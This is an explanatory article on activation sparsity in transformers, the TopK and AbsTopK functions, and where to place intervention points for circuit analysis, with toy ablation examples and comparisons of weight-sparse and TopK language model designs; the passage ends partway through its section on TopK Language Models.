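# Activation sparsity in transformers and the choice of intervention points for circuit analysis

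## What activation sparsity, intervention points and circuits are

Activation sparsity means that only a few of the numbers a neural network computes on any one input differ from zero. It interests researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain what an AI model does by the computation inside it. Much of their work on language models is a search for circuits. A circuit is a part of a model, ideally a small one, that carries out one behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. Researchers find circuits by overwriting values inside the model, at places called intervention points, and measuring how the output changes. Sparse activations leave fewer values to check on each input, but they do not by themselves make the circuit small. The circuit also depends on the choice of intervention points.

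### One block of a transformer

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of d numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of similar blocks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the vector at each token position as a running sum, called the residual stream. A block "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector. Later blocks can therefore use whatever an earlier block added, unless a block in between cancels it.

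Each block has two halves: attention, which moves information between token positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms each position separately. A common version of the block runs as follows, where x is the stream at one position.

1. **Normalisation.** The block makes a rescaled copy of the stream, n, for instance by dividing every coordinate of x by the root mean square of all of them. The stream itself keeps its old value.
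2. **Queries, keys and values.** Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies n by three matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query q = W_Q n, a key k = W_K n and a value v = W_V n.
3. **Softmax attention.** The head takes the dot product of the query at the current position with the key at every position up to and including it, and divides by the square root of the key's length. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1.
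4. **Attention output.** The head averages the value vectors with those weights and multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O, which brings it back to length d.
5. **First addition.** The block adds the outputs of all heads to x, giving x′.
6. **MLP hidden units.** The block normalises x′ to get n′ and computes h = σ(W_1 n′ + b_1). Here σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. One example is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.
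7. **MLP output.** A second matrix brings the result back to length d: m = W_2 h + b_2.
8. **Second addition.** The next block receives x′ + m as its stream.

After the last block a final matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

The matrices W and the vectors b are weights, which are learned in training and stay the same for every input. The other numbers in the list are activations, which the model computes for each input. A channel is one coordinate of the stream, or of a query, key or value vector. A neuron is one entry of h, the MLP's hidden activations after the nonlinearity.

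### Nodes, edges and ablation

A transformer's computation can be drawn as a graph. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a circuit as a subgraph whose nodes are components or units of the model and whose edges are the connections along which information flows between them. This definition does not specify the size of a node. In some studies a node is a whole attention head or MLP, while in others it can be as small as an individual query, key or value activation (*APP*, 2025).

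*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) defines circuits at about the finest grain the architecture allows. Each node is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a single residual stream channel as a block reads or writes it, and each edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. The simplest possible MLP circuit, in which one neuron reads one channel and writes one channel, therefore has three nodes and two edges.

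To test whether a node matters, the analyst intervenes by replacing its activation with another number while the model runs and letting the rest of the computation continue from there. The intervention is an ablation if the replacement is meant to be uninformative. The replacement is usually zero (zero ablation) or the node's average over a dataset (mean ablation).

For example, suppose a toy network has three hidden units and output y = 2h₁ + h₂ + 0.1h₃, and its task is to give a higher output for input A than for input B. The units take the values 3, 4 and 10 on A, and 1, 4 and 8 on B. Their means are 2, 4 and 9.

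| Overwritten | Output on A | Output on B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 11.0 | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| h₁ with its mean, 2 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.2 |
| h₂ with its mean, 4 | 11.0 | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| h₂ with zero | 7.0 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| h₃ with its mean, 9 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| h₂ and h₃ with their means | 10.9 | 6.9 | 4.0 |

Only the first unit matters much for the task. The third has by far the largest activation but hardly matters, because its weight into the output is small. The second is constant, so mean ablation does not change it, whereas zero ablation lowers the output by 4 on both inputs. An analyst who zeroed one unit at a time and looked only at the raw output on B would rank the second unit first, although it does not help distinguish A from B.

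The circuit for this task is therefore h₁ alone. With the other two units held at their means, it reproduces 4.0 of the original gap of 4.2, or about 95 per cent. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, call this ratio faithfulness, measured from a baseline in which every node is ablated (here the baseline gap is zero). They also run the reverse check, ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. In the toy network, this leaves a gap of 0.2, about 5 per cent of the original.

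A third kind of replacement uses the node's value on a different input. Giving h₁ its B value, 1, while the network processes A lowers the output from 11.0 to 7.0, close to the 6.8 that B itself produces. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives the argument for this method, which is that zeros and means can push a model into states that no real input would produce. The paper also automates the search for circuits. In a real transformer most nodes affect the output through other nodes, so the procedure starts at the output, tests the edges that lead into it, keeps the important ones, and does the same for the nodes those edges come from.

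### Why ordinary models give large circuits

Each unit in the toy network had one function, but many neurons in trained language models respond strongly to several things that look unrelated to a human reader. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features (properties of the input that it represents) than it has units.

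*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced superposition in a tiny network trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Directions that are not at right angles interfere, so one active feature looks like a slight activation of its neighbours. But features that are rarely present are rarely present together, so storing more of them lowers the network's overall error despite the interference.

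Superposition seems likely in the residual stream. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has channels. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues calculated that halfway through a 50-block model, 100 times as many neurons as channels have already written to the stream. But superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point to work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons for all its features.

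Even without superposition, an analyst would need a reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. One reason is a privileged basis, which is a set of coordinates that the architecture itself singles out. The neurons of an MLP have one because σ acts on each of them separately. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1), so the result depends on the choice of axes. An ordinary transformer has no such step in the residual stream. One could rotate the stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get the same model, so in theory a feature may lie along any direction. However, Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* found that the stream's coordinates do carry special significance in trained models, and tentatively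 attributed this to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with the axes, but it does not guarantee one feature per neuron.

A top-k function keeps the k largest coordinates of a vector and zeroes the rest. It too acts on particular axes, so placing one in a model gives that vector a privileged basis.

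This makes circuits in ordinary, dense models large. If a concept is spread over many units, the circuit must include all of them, and each unit in a dense model has a nonzero weight to nearly everything it could connect to. A neuron that reads from and writes to a residual stream of 2,048 channels has 4,096 edges. Gao and colleagues compared a dense model with a weight-sparse one that predicted text equally well, and the dense model needed circuits roughly 16 times larger to reach the same loss on simple tasks.

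The size of a circuit depends partly on which units the analyst counts as nodes. Arora and colleagues looked for the nodes behind subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model. Using the MLP's neurons as nodes instead of the coordinates of its output shrank the circuit about a hundredfold. They hypothesize that this is because the neurons form a privileged basis. With a better method for ranking nodes, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness, though the weights between them are still dense.

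### Three kinds of sparsity

Leo Gao, the first author of the weight-sparse work, distinguishes three easily confused ideas in a short post titled *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*.

In Gao's wording, activation sparsity means that each feature is active only occasionally. The standard example is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an added network that rewrites an activation vector in terms of a much larger set of units. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses SAEs that keep 32 units active per token, while a typical SAE has around 32,000 units. Gao's definition concerns how often each feature is active across many inputs, whereas a top-k function limits how many units are active on one input by keeping only the k largest. The two kinds of sparsity usually occur together, but a unit that is among the k largest on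 every input satisfies the top-k rule and is always active.

Circuit sparsity means that most features have no connection to most other features. To encourage this directly, Farnik and colleagues trained one SAE on the input of an MLP and another on its output, with a penalty on the Jacobian, which measures how much each output feature changes when each input feature changes slightly. The penalty made the Jacobian much sparser and slightly reduced reconstruction quality. Training the pair took about twice as long as training a single SAE.

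Weight sparsity means that most of the model's weights are exactly zero. In the sparsest transformers trained by Gao and colleagues, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. If the neurons and channels of such a model are taken as its features, its circuits are sparse too, because a zero weight is a missing connection on every input. Gao's post describes the high cost of training these models as "terrible".

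For a top-k function, the most important distinction is between activation sparsity and circuit sparsity. A unit's value starts as a weighted sum over everything upstream of it. The top-k function then keeps or discards the result, without changing how many weights went into it.

Suppose the SAEs on either side of an MLP each have 32,000 units, with 32 active on any token. On a single token, each active output unit may depend on each active input unit, which makes 1,024 possible links. Other tokens activate different units and add their own links, so over a whole dataset the number of possible links approaches 32,000 times 32,000, or about a billion. Many of these links will be weak. But according to *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, a post about training added networks whose units have few connections, each unit in an ordinary SAE is usually slightly sensitive to a long tail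 of upstream units, which together can have a large effect. The post describes this as unsurprising, because standard SAE training doesn't reward having few connections.

### Which units a circuit can contain

A circuit can contain only units that the analyst made available as nodes. In the definitions of *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), what counts as a node or an edge depends on both the network's architecture and the level of detail the user chooses. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the circuits researchers discover vary with how they define the graph, select edges and measure faithfulness.

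The toy network shows how this can mislead. Suppose the analyst can intervene only on two mixtures of h₁ and h₃, u = h₁ + h₃ and w = h₁ − h₃. On A these are 13 and −7, and on B they are 9 and −7. Holding u at its mean of 11 completely closes the gap between A and B, while holding w at its mean changes nothing. The analyst therefore reports a circuit of one node, u, with a faithfulness of 100 per cent, higher than the score for h₁. Yet most of u's value comes from h₃, the unit that hardly matters, and no further ablation of u or w as a whole will reveal that.

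A circuit may be missing some units. The sparsely connected transcoders mentioned above reuse the original model's attention weights, which the post describes as a deficiency. A circuit built from them can include what a head copies from one token to another, but it has no node that could explain why the head attended to the token it copied from.

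## Choosing the function that keeps only k units active

Researchers use two versions of the top-k function, which differ in how they treat negative numbers.

### TopK and AbsTopK

Let x be a vector with d entries, and let τ be the kth largest of them. TopK returns a vector y of the same length, where

- y_i = x_i if x_i ≥ τ, and
- y_i = 0 otherwise.

AbsTopK ranks the entries by their distance from zero instead. If μ is the kth largest of |x_1|, …, |x_d|, then

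- y_i = x_i if |x_i| ≥ μ, and
- y_i = 0 otherwise.

AbsTopK preserves the signs of the entries it keeps. If two entries tie for kth place, these formulas keep more than k entries, so *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) adds a tie-breaking rule, such as preferring the entry that comes first.

Here is what the two functions do to a vector of eight entries with k = 2.

| | Vector |
|---|---|
| Input | (0.2, −3.1, 1.4, 0.9, −0.5, 2.6, −1.2, 0.1) |
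| TopK output | (0, 0, 1.4, 0, 0, 2.6, 0, 0) |
| AbsTopK output | (0, −3.1, 0, 0, 0, 2.6, 0, 0) |

TopK discards −3.1, the entry furthest from zero, because it ranks last by value.

Many implementations also apply ReLU, so that TopK never returns a negative number. In the example this would make a difference only from k = 6 upwards, since five entries are positive. At k = 6, plain TopK would let −0.5 through, and the version with ReLU would return zero in its place. In SAEs, where k is usually tiny next to the number of units, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that training went the same way with and without the ReLU. (Leo Gao led this earlier OpenAI paper too.)

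### When a negative value carries meaning

Whether to keep a negative activation such as −3.1 depends on how later layers use the sign. In the weight-sparse model of Gao and colleagues, one channel in the circuit that closes quotations is positive on a double quotation mark and negative on a single one. TopK would tend to set the negative values to zero, so later layers would receive a zero for a single quotation mark and might receive the same value when there is no quotation mark.

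Signs matter in attention too, because an attention score is a sum of products. A query value of −2 and a key value of −3 add 6 to the score, just as 2 and 3 do. AbsTopK therefore makes sense for the weight-sparse model, where k is generally a quarter of the vector's length, as in the example above. The choice of function matters less for MLP neurons. GPT-2-style models pass these through GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU whose output never falls below about −0.17, so a neuron can be strongly active only in the positive direction.

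An SAE that allows only positive activations needs two units for a concept with two opposite poles, while one that also allows negative activations can use a single unit. Zhu and colleagues show an AbsTopK unit that is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. A TopK SAE would need a unit for each word, but only one would be active at a time, so it would need more units in total but not a larger k.

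The evidence that AbsTopK improves reconstruction is mixed. Across four language models, Zhu and colleagues found that AbsTopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than TopK SAEs at most sparsity levels. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the opposite on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, and DINOv2, an image model, and suggests that differences in training procedure may explain the conflict. AbsTopK units are also harder to interpret, because the analyst must work out what each sign means, and the two meanings need not be opposites.

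### Training with a hard cut-off

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the model's error. If an entry survives the top-k function, its output equals its input, so a small change passes straight through. If the function discards the entry, its output stays at zero after a small change, so no error signal flows back through it. In the TopK example, the step adjusts the weights that feed 2.6 and 1.4 but not those that feed 0.9, even if that unit would have been more useful. The gradient also doesn't account for swaps. If 0.9 rose past 1.4, the function would abruptly drop one unit and admit the other.

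In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) trained autoencoders, networks that encode an input and then reconstruct it, and kept only the k hidden units with the largest activations. With k = 15 on images of handwritten digits, the first few passes through the data could tie particular units to particular groups of images. Training then kept reinforcing those units and never adjusted the others. Units that have stopped activating are called dead units. To address this, Makhzani and Frey started with k = 100, lowered it steadily to 15 over the first half of training, and held it there.

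Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, keep k fixed and fade out the discarded entries instead:

y = α f(x) + (1 − α) ( f(x) ⊙ 1{x ≥ τ_k(x)} )

Here f is an ordinary nonlinearity such as ReLU, and τ_k(x) is the kth largest entry of x. 1{…} equals 1 for entries that reach τ_k(x) and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The factor α falls linearly from 1 to 0 during the first 20 per cent of training steps. For entries that reach τ_k(x), the two terms add up to f(x_i) throughout training. For the others, the output is α f(x_i).

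Halfway through the fade, at α = 0.5, the example vector keeps 2.6 and 1.4 in full and 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 at half strength. ReLU removes the negative entries. Positive units outside the top k still receive gradients, scaled by α, until the fade ends. Takahashi and colleagues report that this annealing greatly improved convergence.

Annealing gives every unit an early chance, but it cannot rescue one that dies later. There are two common repairs:

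- **Resampling.** Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, check their model's neurons every 1,000 steps and randomly reinitialise any that are active less than about five times in a million. Dead neurons were rare in most of their 35 models, but in the widest one with k = 8 they still made up 22.9 per cent.
- **An auxiliary loss.** The 2024 SAE paper by Gao and colleagues adds a training objective in which dead units try to reconstruct whatever error the live units leave, which gives them a gradient again. The paper also starts the encoder's weights as a mirror image of the decoder's. Together these measures left 7 per cent of units dead in an SAE with 16 million of them, while experiments without any countermeasures reached 90 per cent. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts the same loss to added networks that span several layers.

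The auxiliary loss does not always prevent dead units. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test of SAEs on synthetic data, found that dead units became more common when only about 15 units were active per input, even with the loss. Many of these units still fired, but extremely rarely. In the weight-sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues keep at least four nonzero weights for each neuron and attention channel to reduce the risk of dead neurons, but they still list dead neurons among the inefficiencies of their method.

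### Softer ways to get sparsity

Makhzani and Frey's function became widely used in language-model interpretability with the 2024 SAE paper. Before then, most SAEs used sparsity penalties, and some researchers had tried softer functions.

The softest function is SoLU (softmax linear unit), which Anthropic researchers proposed in 2022. It multiplies each entry by its softmax weight, so large entries suppress small ones. In the example vector, 2.6 becomes about 1.51, 1.4 becomes 0.24, 0.9 becomes 0.10 and −3.1 becomes −0.006. No entry is exactly zero, so an analyst cannot rule out any unit, even though the result looks sparse. Korznikov and colleagues add that low activations may hide a neuron's additional meanings rather than remove them.

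An L1 penalty adds λ times the sum of the absolute values of the SAE's activations to the training loss. This pushes unneeded units to zero, but it also lowers the values of needed ones. Suppose one unit should take the value 3 for perfect reconstruction. Training minimises (3 − z)² + λz, which has its minimum at z = 3 − λ/2, so with λ = 1 the unit settles at 2.5. The 2024 SAE paper tested for this shrinkage by re-optimising the values of the active units in trained SAEs while keeping the same units active. The values tended to rise in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, but not in those with TopK. An L1 penalty also requires adjusting λ by trial to reach a desired number of active units.

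JumpReLU avoids the shrinkage by passing an entry unchanged if it reaches a learned threshold θ and returning zero otherwise. Because the output jumps at θ, training needs an approximate gradient to learn the threshold. The number of active units varies with the input. With θ = 1, JumpReLU keeps 1.4 and 2.6 from the example vector, just as TopK does. If every entry were half as large, it would keep only 1.3, while TopK would still keep two.

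In the 2024 comparison, TopK SAEs with 32,768 units reconstructed activations better at a given sparsity than SAEs with ReLU or a threshold. They did about as well as "gated" SAEs, which compute whether a unit is active separately from how active it is. Gao and colleagues made a similar comparison for weights on a toy language task, where a smooth penalty on the number of nonzero weights gave slightly higher loss than top-k selection at every sparsity level.

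For circuit analysis, the main benefit of an exact k is that no token can have more than k active units at that place. It also makes models easier to compare, because the researcher sets the sparsity directly. The drawback is that easy and hard tokens get the same k, which the 2024 paper calls "likely suboptimal". The paper also found that SAEs overfit to their k. Allowing slightly more active units after training improved reconstruction, but allowing many more made it substantially worse.

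*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK, a compromise that keeps the kB largest activations across a batch of B tokens. Tokens therefore have k active units on average, but the number varies between tokens. After training, a fixed threshold determines which units stay active.

### Intervening before or after the function

With a fixed threshold, each unit switches on or off regardless of the others. Top-k keeps only the k units with the largest activations, so removing one can let another in. This can happen if the analyst removes the unit before top-k is applied, but not after.

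Suppose we apply AbsTopK with k = 2 to the example vector, and a later layer computes s = y₂ − 2y₃ + y₆, where y₂, y₃ and y₆ are the outputs for the entries −3.1, 1.4 and 2.6. The analyst wants to know how much the second unit matters.

| Intervention | Output of AbsTopK | s |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, −3.1, 0, 0, 0, 2.6, 0, 0) | −0.5 |
| set −3.1 to zero before AbsTopK | (0, 0, 1.4, 0, 0, 2.6, 0, 0) | −0.2 |
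| set −3.1 to zero after AbsTopK | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2.6, 0, 0) | 2.6 |

If the analyst zeroes the unit before the function, 1.4 takes its place and s changes by only 0.3. If the analyst zeroes it afterwards, only 2.6 remains and s changes by 3.1, so the unit looks about ten times as important. Both numbers are correct, but the first includes the effect of the replacement unit, while the second measures only what the later layer does with the value −3.1.

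The effect of overwriting a unit also depends on whether the new value is inserted before or after the top-k function. A large value inserted before it can cause the function to zero out a unit that the analyst didn't change, while one inserted after it can leave k + 1 units active.

Intervening after AbsTopK is usually cleaner for finding circuits, because each intervention then changes only one unit there. Gao and colleagues put their pruning masks after the MLP's activation function and after the query, key and value activations, which suggests that they intervene after AbsTopK. However, a unit outside the circuit can still take one of the k places from a circuit unit, even though the mask then overwrites the outside unit's activation. The intervention also changes the input to the next AbsTopK, and so may change which units it keeps.

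### Why top-k is slow, and what approximations cost

AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying matrices. Finding the k largest entries of a vector is a different kind of work, because no processor can tell whether an entry belongs in the top k without information about the rest of the vector. *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K* (Samaga, Yerram and colleagues, 2025) timed this step for the top 2 per cent of MLP activations in Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. On Google's TPUv5e chip, it took 27 times as long as the matrix multiplication that produced the activations, and on Nvidia's A100 it took 4.8 times as long. *Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that finding the top k can slow training about tenfold.

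Sorting does more work than necessary, since the function needs only the cut-off and not the full order. One can find the cut-off by bisection: guess a threshold, count the entries above it, and raise or lower the guess. For AbsTopK on the example vector with k = 3, the search starts halfway between 0 and 3.1:

1. At 1.55, two magnitudes are above the threshold, which is too few.
2. At 0.775, five are above it, which is too many.
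3. At about 1.16, four are above it, still too many.
4. At about 1.36, exactly three are above it, and the search stops.

Gao and colleagues report that bisection is much faster than PyTorch's standard routine, which uses a radix sort, because bisection writes very little to memory. Makhzani and Frey had already suggested in 2013 that repeated thresholding could replace sorting.

Estimating the threshold in one step is even faster. You et al. compute the mean and standard deviation of the entries and, assuming a normal distribution, estimate the threshold that about k of them should exceed. For the example vector with k = 2, the estimate is about 1.21, and exactly two entries exceed it. The method then subtracts the threshold from those two entries, leaving about 1.39 and 0.19, which reintroduces a form of shrinkage.

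Another approach splits the vector into buckets and takes the largest few entries of each. Key, Ribar and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Top-k for Increased Parallelism*, used it to make the top-k step of one sparse attention method more than four times faster, with almost no loss of quality. The approach misses some of the largest entries when too many of them share a bucket. For example, AbsTopK with k = 2 could put the odd positions of the example vector in one bucket and the even positions in the other, then take one entry from each. It would return 1.4 and −3.1 and miss 2.6, which shares a bucket with −3.1.

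How the buckets divide the data matters because neighbouring values in real data are often correlated, so the largest ones cluster. Key and colleagues found that buckets of adjacent entries missed many of the largest values, while buckets of entries spaced at regular intervals worked well.

When Gao and colleagues tried this algorithm in early experiments on the weight-sparse models, the buckets lined up with the rows of the matrix, which imposed an unintended structure and made training worse. This is probably because each bucket keeps the same number of entries, so if each row is a bucket, every row must keep the same number of weights, however important they are. The problem seems to have been this pattern rather than the approximation itself, since they report that training tolerates inexact selection as long as the final few steps are exact.

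Buckets also change the effect of intervening before the function is applied. If the algorithm keeps a fixed number of units from each bucket and does no final ranking across buckets, a unit that the analyst removes can be replaced only by another from the same bucket.

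## Placing the top-k function inside the transformer

A top-k function limits the number of active units only in the vector it acts on. A transformer block computes many vectors, so the designer has to choose which ones to make sparse. Three designs from 2025 and 2026 make different choices.

| Design | Where the function acts | Units kept per token | What stays dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer (Gao and colleagues) | every node position in every block | 1 in 4 | the residual stream and the attention pattern |
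| TopK Language Model (Takahashi and colleagues) | the residual stream after every layer but the last two | 64 of 2,048, or 1 in 32 | queries, keys, values, MLP neurons, attention pattern, weights |
| Sparse Transformer (Korznikov and colleagues) | MLP neurons only | 8 of 8,192, or 1 in 1,024 | the residual stream, all of attention, weights |

The three groups trained on different text (Python code, educational web pages and short children's stories), so each group's losses can be compared only with those of its own dense models.

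### AbsTopK at every node position

The weight-sparse transformer is close to GPT-2 in design. In most experiments it has eight layers, a residual stream of 2,048 channels and a context of 256 tokens. Gao and colleagues put AbsTopK between the operations of each block, in this order:

1. on the normalised copy of the stream that attention reads
2. on the queries, the keys and the values, each separately
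3. on the output of attention, just before the block adds it to the stream
4. on the normalised copy of the stream that the MLP reads
5. on the MLP neurons, after the GELU nonlinearity
6. on the output of the MLP, just before the second addition

These are also the places where the paper defines its nodes, so every unit that can appear in a circuit has passed through AbsTopK.

Each layer has two residual reads, two residual writes, and the queries, keys and values. These seven vectors have 2,048 units each, or 14,336 nodes in total. An MLP four times as wide as the residual stream adds 8,192 neurons, bringing the layer to 22,528 nodes. AbsTopK keeps a quarter of each vector, so 5,632 nodes per layer are active on any one token. Eight layers have 180,224 nodes, of which 45,056 are active per token.

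The fourfold width is consistent with the size of a published model. OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, the download page for the model used in the paper's bracket-counting example, lists 0.4 billion parameters. With a fourfold MLP, each layer would have about 16.8 million attention weights and 33.6 million MLP weights. Eight layers and the two embedding matrices would total about 0.41 billion weights, including those that are zero.

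Most of the models use 16 channels per head, compared with 64 in GPT-2, so a stream of 2,048 channels has 128 heads. Gao and colleagues found, anecdotally, that small heads are more likely to have a single function, although they run less efficiently.

AbsTopK acts on all 2,048 query channels together, before the model divides them among the heads, and keeps the 512 largest in magnitude. One head may therefore keep all 16 of its query channels on a token while another keeps none, and the same holds for keys and values. Because the heads share one limit, an analyst who overwrites a query channel before AbsTopK can switch a channel in a different head on or off.

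A head that keeps no query channels still produces an output. Its query is zero, so its score with every key is zero, and the softmax gives every position the same weight. The head then writes the plain average of its values. Its output is zero only if its value channels are zero too.

Some of the models can also quieten a head with an attention sink, a learned number b for each head that adds e^b to the denominator of the softmax. Part of the attention weight then goes to a dummy position that contributes nothing. Suppose b is 5 and a head's query is zero on the hundredth token. The 100 real positions share 100/(100 + e^5), or about 40 per cent, of the weight, and the sink takes the rest. Gao and colleagues found that sinks gave cleaner attention circuits and hardly changed the loss.

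### Why the residual stream stays dense

AbsTopK acts on what each block reads from and writes to the residual stream, but not on the stream itself. The stream is a sum of writes, and a sum of sparse vectors is usually less sparse than its parts. If each write filled 512 of the 2,048 channels at random, the two writes in one layer would leave about 56 per cent of the channels empty, and the sixteen writes in eight layers would leave only about 1 per cent empty. Real writes are not random, and the token's embedding fills some channels from the start, but Gao and colleagues report that entries of the stream are rarely exactly zero.

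One could also apply AbsTopK to the residual stream itself, but every later layer would then lose the values outside the top k. When AbsTopK acts on a block's own copy of the stream, the channels it zeroes there remain available to the next block.

The table below follows a stream of eight channels with k = 2, the same one-in-four ratio. For simplicity, the stream starts empty. Attention and the MLP each write to two channels, and the next block reads the result. The last four rows compare two kinds of normalisation. RMSNorm divides every channel by the root mean square of all eight, here 2.29. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, subtracts the mean of the channels, here 1, and then divides by their standard deviation, here 2.06.

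| Channel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention writes | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| MLP writes | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Stream | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 5 |
| After RMSNorm | 1.31 | 0 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 | −0.87 | 0 | 2.18 |
| Next block reads | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.18 |
| After LayerNorm | 0.97 | −0.49 | 0.49 | −0.49 | −0.49 | −1.46 | −0.49 | 1.94 |
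| Next block would read | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.46 | 0 | 1.94 |

With RMSNorm, the next block reads channels 1 and 8. Channels 3 and 6 stay in the residual stream, and a later block can still read them if they rank higher by then.

LayerNorm would give a worse result. It would set the four unwritten channels to −0.49, as far from zero as channel 3, which holds a real value. AbsTopK would also choose channel 6 over channel 1, although channel 1 has the larger value in the stream, because subtracting the mean pushes negative entries away from zero. Gao and colleagues chose RMSNorm so that zero keeps a special meaning in the stream.

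Their other reason is that RMSNorm keeps zero weights at zero. A normalisation layer usually has a learned scale for each channel, and with RMSNorm these scales can be multiplied into the next matrix without changing which weights are zero. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which can make zero weights effectively nonzero. Suppose a neuron's only nonzero weight is a 1 on channel 1. After LayerNorm, its input depends on channel 1 minus the mean of all eight channels, which is equivalent to a weight of 7/8 on channel 1 and −1/8 on each of the others. The neuron would appear to have one incoming edge but would really have eight, or 2,048 in the full model.

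RMSNorm still leaves some dense dependence, because its divisor involves all the channels. If an analyst zeroes the MLP's write to channel 8, the root mean square falls from 2.29 to 1.46. The value the next block reads from channel 1 then rises from 1.31 to 2.06, although channel 1 itself has not changed.

The vector that attention produces before the matrix W_O is also dense. Each position has its own 512 active value channels, so an average over many positions can be nonzero in almost every channel. The paper defines no nodes on this vector.

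The model has one deliberately dense part, a table separate from the network with a row for each of the 2,048 tokens in the vocabulary. The model adds the row for the most recent token directly to the final scores. The table stores which tokens tend to follow each token, and its 4.2 million entries are easy to interpret. Without it, the sparse weights would have to store the same frequencies. In the smallest networks, which have about 0.9 million nonzero weights, the table would hold over four times as many numbers as the rest of the model.

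### How much activation sparsity a weight-sparse model needs

Gao and colleagues judged their models by the loss on ordinary Python code and the average size of the circuits required for 20 simple tasks. Lower is better for both. They varied one setting at a time to see the effect of each design choice.

Reducing the number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller but raises the loss. Adding parameters while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both measures. Some activation sparsity also improves the trade-off, but with too much, models do worse on both measures than less sparse ones. The usual setting is therefore one nonzero activation in four, which the paper describes as mild.

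Weight sparsity also produces some activation sparsity by itself. Entries in the residual stream are rarely exactly zero, so Gao and colleagues measured sparsity by kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If a fraction p of the entries are +1 or −1 in equal numbers and the others are zero, the kurtosis is 1/p, so it is 4 when a quarter of the entries are nonzero and 100 when 1 in 100 are.

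The kurtosis of the final residual stream rose as the number of nonzero weights fell and as the total number of parameters grew. Across the tested models, the logarithm of the mean kurtosis ranged from roughly 2.25 to 4.25, which corresponds to a mean kurtosis of about 9 to 70 if the logarithms are natural. Since k is normally a fixed fraction of the vector's length, the weights probably caused the rise.

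In an SAE, k is typically about a thousandth of the units, and a much larger k would let each unit take on several meanings. Gao and colleagues set k to a quarter of the units and also claim that weight sparsity prevents this.

If a neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, the model plausibly has less to gain from spreading a concept over many of them, however many are active. Active units that have no connection to the circuit also matter less to the analyst. On one token the model has about 45,000 active nodes, but a neuron with four incoming weights can respond to at most four of them.

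The evidence for the claim is indirect, because the same comparison of loss and circuit size does not measure how many meanings each unit has. Gao and colleagues also report that in circuits for more complex tasks, concepts are often still spread across several nodes that also do other work, though much less than in dense models. They think wider models might fix this, but also suggest that a little superposition may be useful to the model.

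Gao and colleagues estimate that training and running models with this design takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models with comparable capability. The main reason is that the zero weights are scattered, and a GPU's fast matrix units cannot skip them. On Nvidia's H100 chip, those units can do about 989 trillion operations per second, against about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. AbsTopK also takes up a significant share of the running time.

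### Cutting the residual stream itself

Takahashi and colleagues make the opposite choice about the stream. In their TopK Language Models, the function acts on the hidden state, the vector that one layer passes to the next. Only 64 channels stay active, and the rest of the vector is zero when the next layer receives it. The last two layers have no such cut, to preserve the model's expressive power near the output. (The paper calls the coordinates of the hidden state neurons, but in the terms used here they are residual stream channels.)

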